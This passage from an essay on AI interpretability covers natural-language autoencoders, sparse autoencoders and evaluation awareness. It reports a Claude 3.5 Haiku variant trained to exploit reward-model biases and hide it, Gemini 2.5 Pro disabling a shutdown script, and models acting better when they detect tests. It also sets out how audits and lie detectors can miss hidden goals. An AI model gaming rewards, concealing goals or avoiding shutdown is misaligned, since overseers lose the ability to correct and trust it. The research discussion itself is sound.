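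This doesn't undermine the language-switching result, which the researchers checked against the training data. It matters more for evaluation awareness, where nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured awareness by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if the description of any of these tokens indicated a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

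The rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing real conversations that look artificial with natural-looking tests announced in an earlier message. If the descriptions mention a test mainly for the real conversations, they are probably tracking artificial wording.

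One experiment gives clearer evidence that NLAs can be useful, because the researchers planted the behavior to be discovered and so knew the right answer. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with an NLA could discover the underlying cause of the model's behavior without searching the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed features for individual biases but not the idea that connected them. However, an NLA trained on a later layer also mentioned specific biases but not the general strategy.

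### Showing that a tendency is absent

Detecting an instance of deception requires only one feature on one input. To show that a model will never deceive its users, researchers need to know what every relevant feature does on every input the model might receive, including features that nobody has examined. They also need to know what combinations of features do, even when each feature seems harmless individually.

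Testing can put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, but that limit may be too high. If a behaviour occurs in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, there is still about a 5% chance that 10,000 tests will find no cases. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day would produce 300 cases a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

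Looking inside the model helps with the second problem, but a tool that finds nothing may have missed something. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive SAE feature doesn't show that the information is absent, because a more specialised feature may carry it. NLAs can miss things too. In one test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the NLA measure flagged fewer responses than a search of the written text did. The NLA descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even for tokens next to where the model wrote it.

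The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat the lack of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong.

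*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying he doesn't expect researchers to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees. In the same 2025 interview, podcast host Rob Wiblin summarises a more modest hope, that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help if other safety methods fill the gaps. A tool that can read a concept on 90% of occasions will almost certainly find it within ten occasions, but more data won't help with the 10% of concepts that the tool can't read.

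Researchers can still use audits to make a tendency less likely. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit finds 90% of planted goals without raising false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

This assumes that goals that develop on their own are as easy to find as goals that researchers plant. Nobody can check this without examples of goals that developed on their own, and a goal the model learned to hide during training could be much harder to find.

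### Useful tools or full mechanisms?

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these limits about what to work on. The DeepMind team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It now wants researchers to test their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal.

The team's best reason is that researchers need to find out when they are wrong. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team reduced the reconstruction error of SAEs but learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable. They learned what an SAE was good for from tests on unfamiliar text and unlearning, not from its lower error.

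The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they had explained the behaviour without examining any features.

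In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse transformers described earlier, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. He also thinks progress towards simple and accurate circuits shows that the goal is still worth pursuing.

An example from the DeepMind team's own essay supports his argument. A lie detector might score very well on a benchmark by recognising sentences such as "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people without writing anything so obvious. The team would respond by testing the detector on other kinds of deception. But researchers who knew which features the detector relied on could predict the failure before anyone thought of the right test.

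A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no person could hold a full explanation in their head, because the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. A more achievable goal would be to be able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. That would still require methods that work on whichever part of the model the question concerns.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop and would welcome a complicated method that did better on important tasks. It also accepts tasks that measure understanding, such as finding a planted goal. The two sides disagree mainly about whether success on the tasks available now will prepare researchers for the failures that matter most. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are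 good enough to address crucial failures that behavioural tests don't handle well, such as deception by a model that behaves well during testing.
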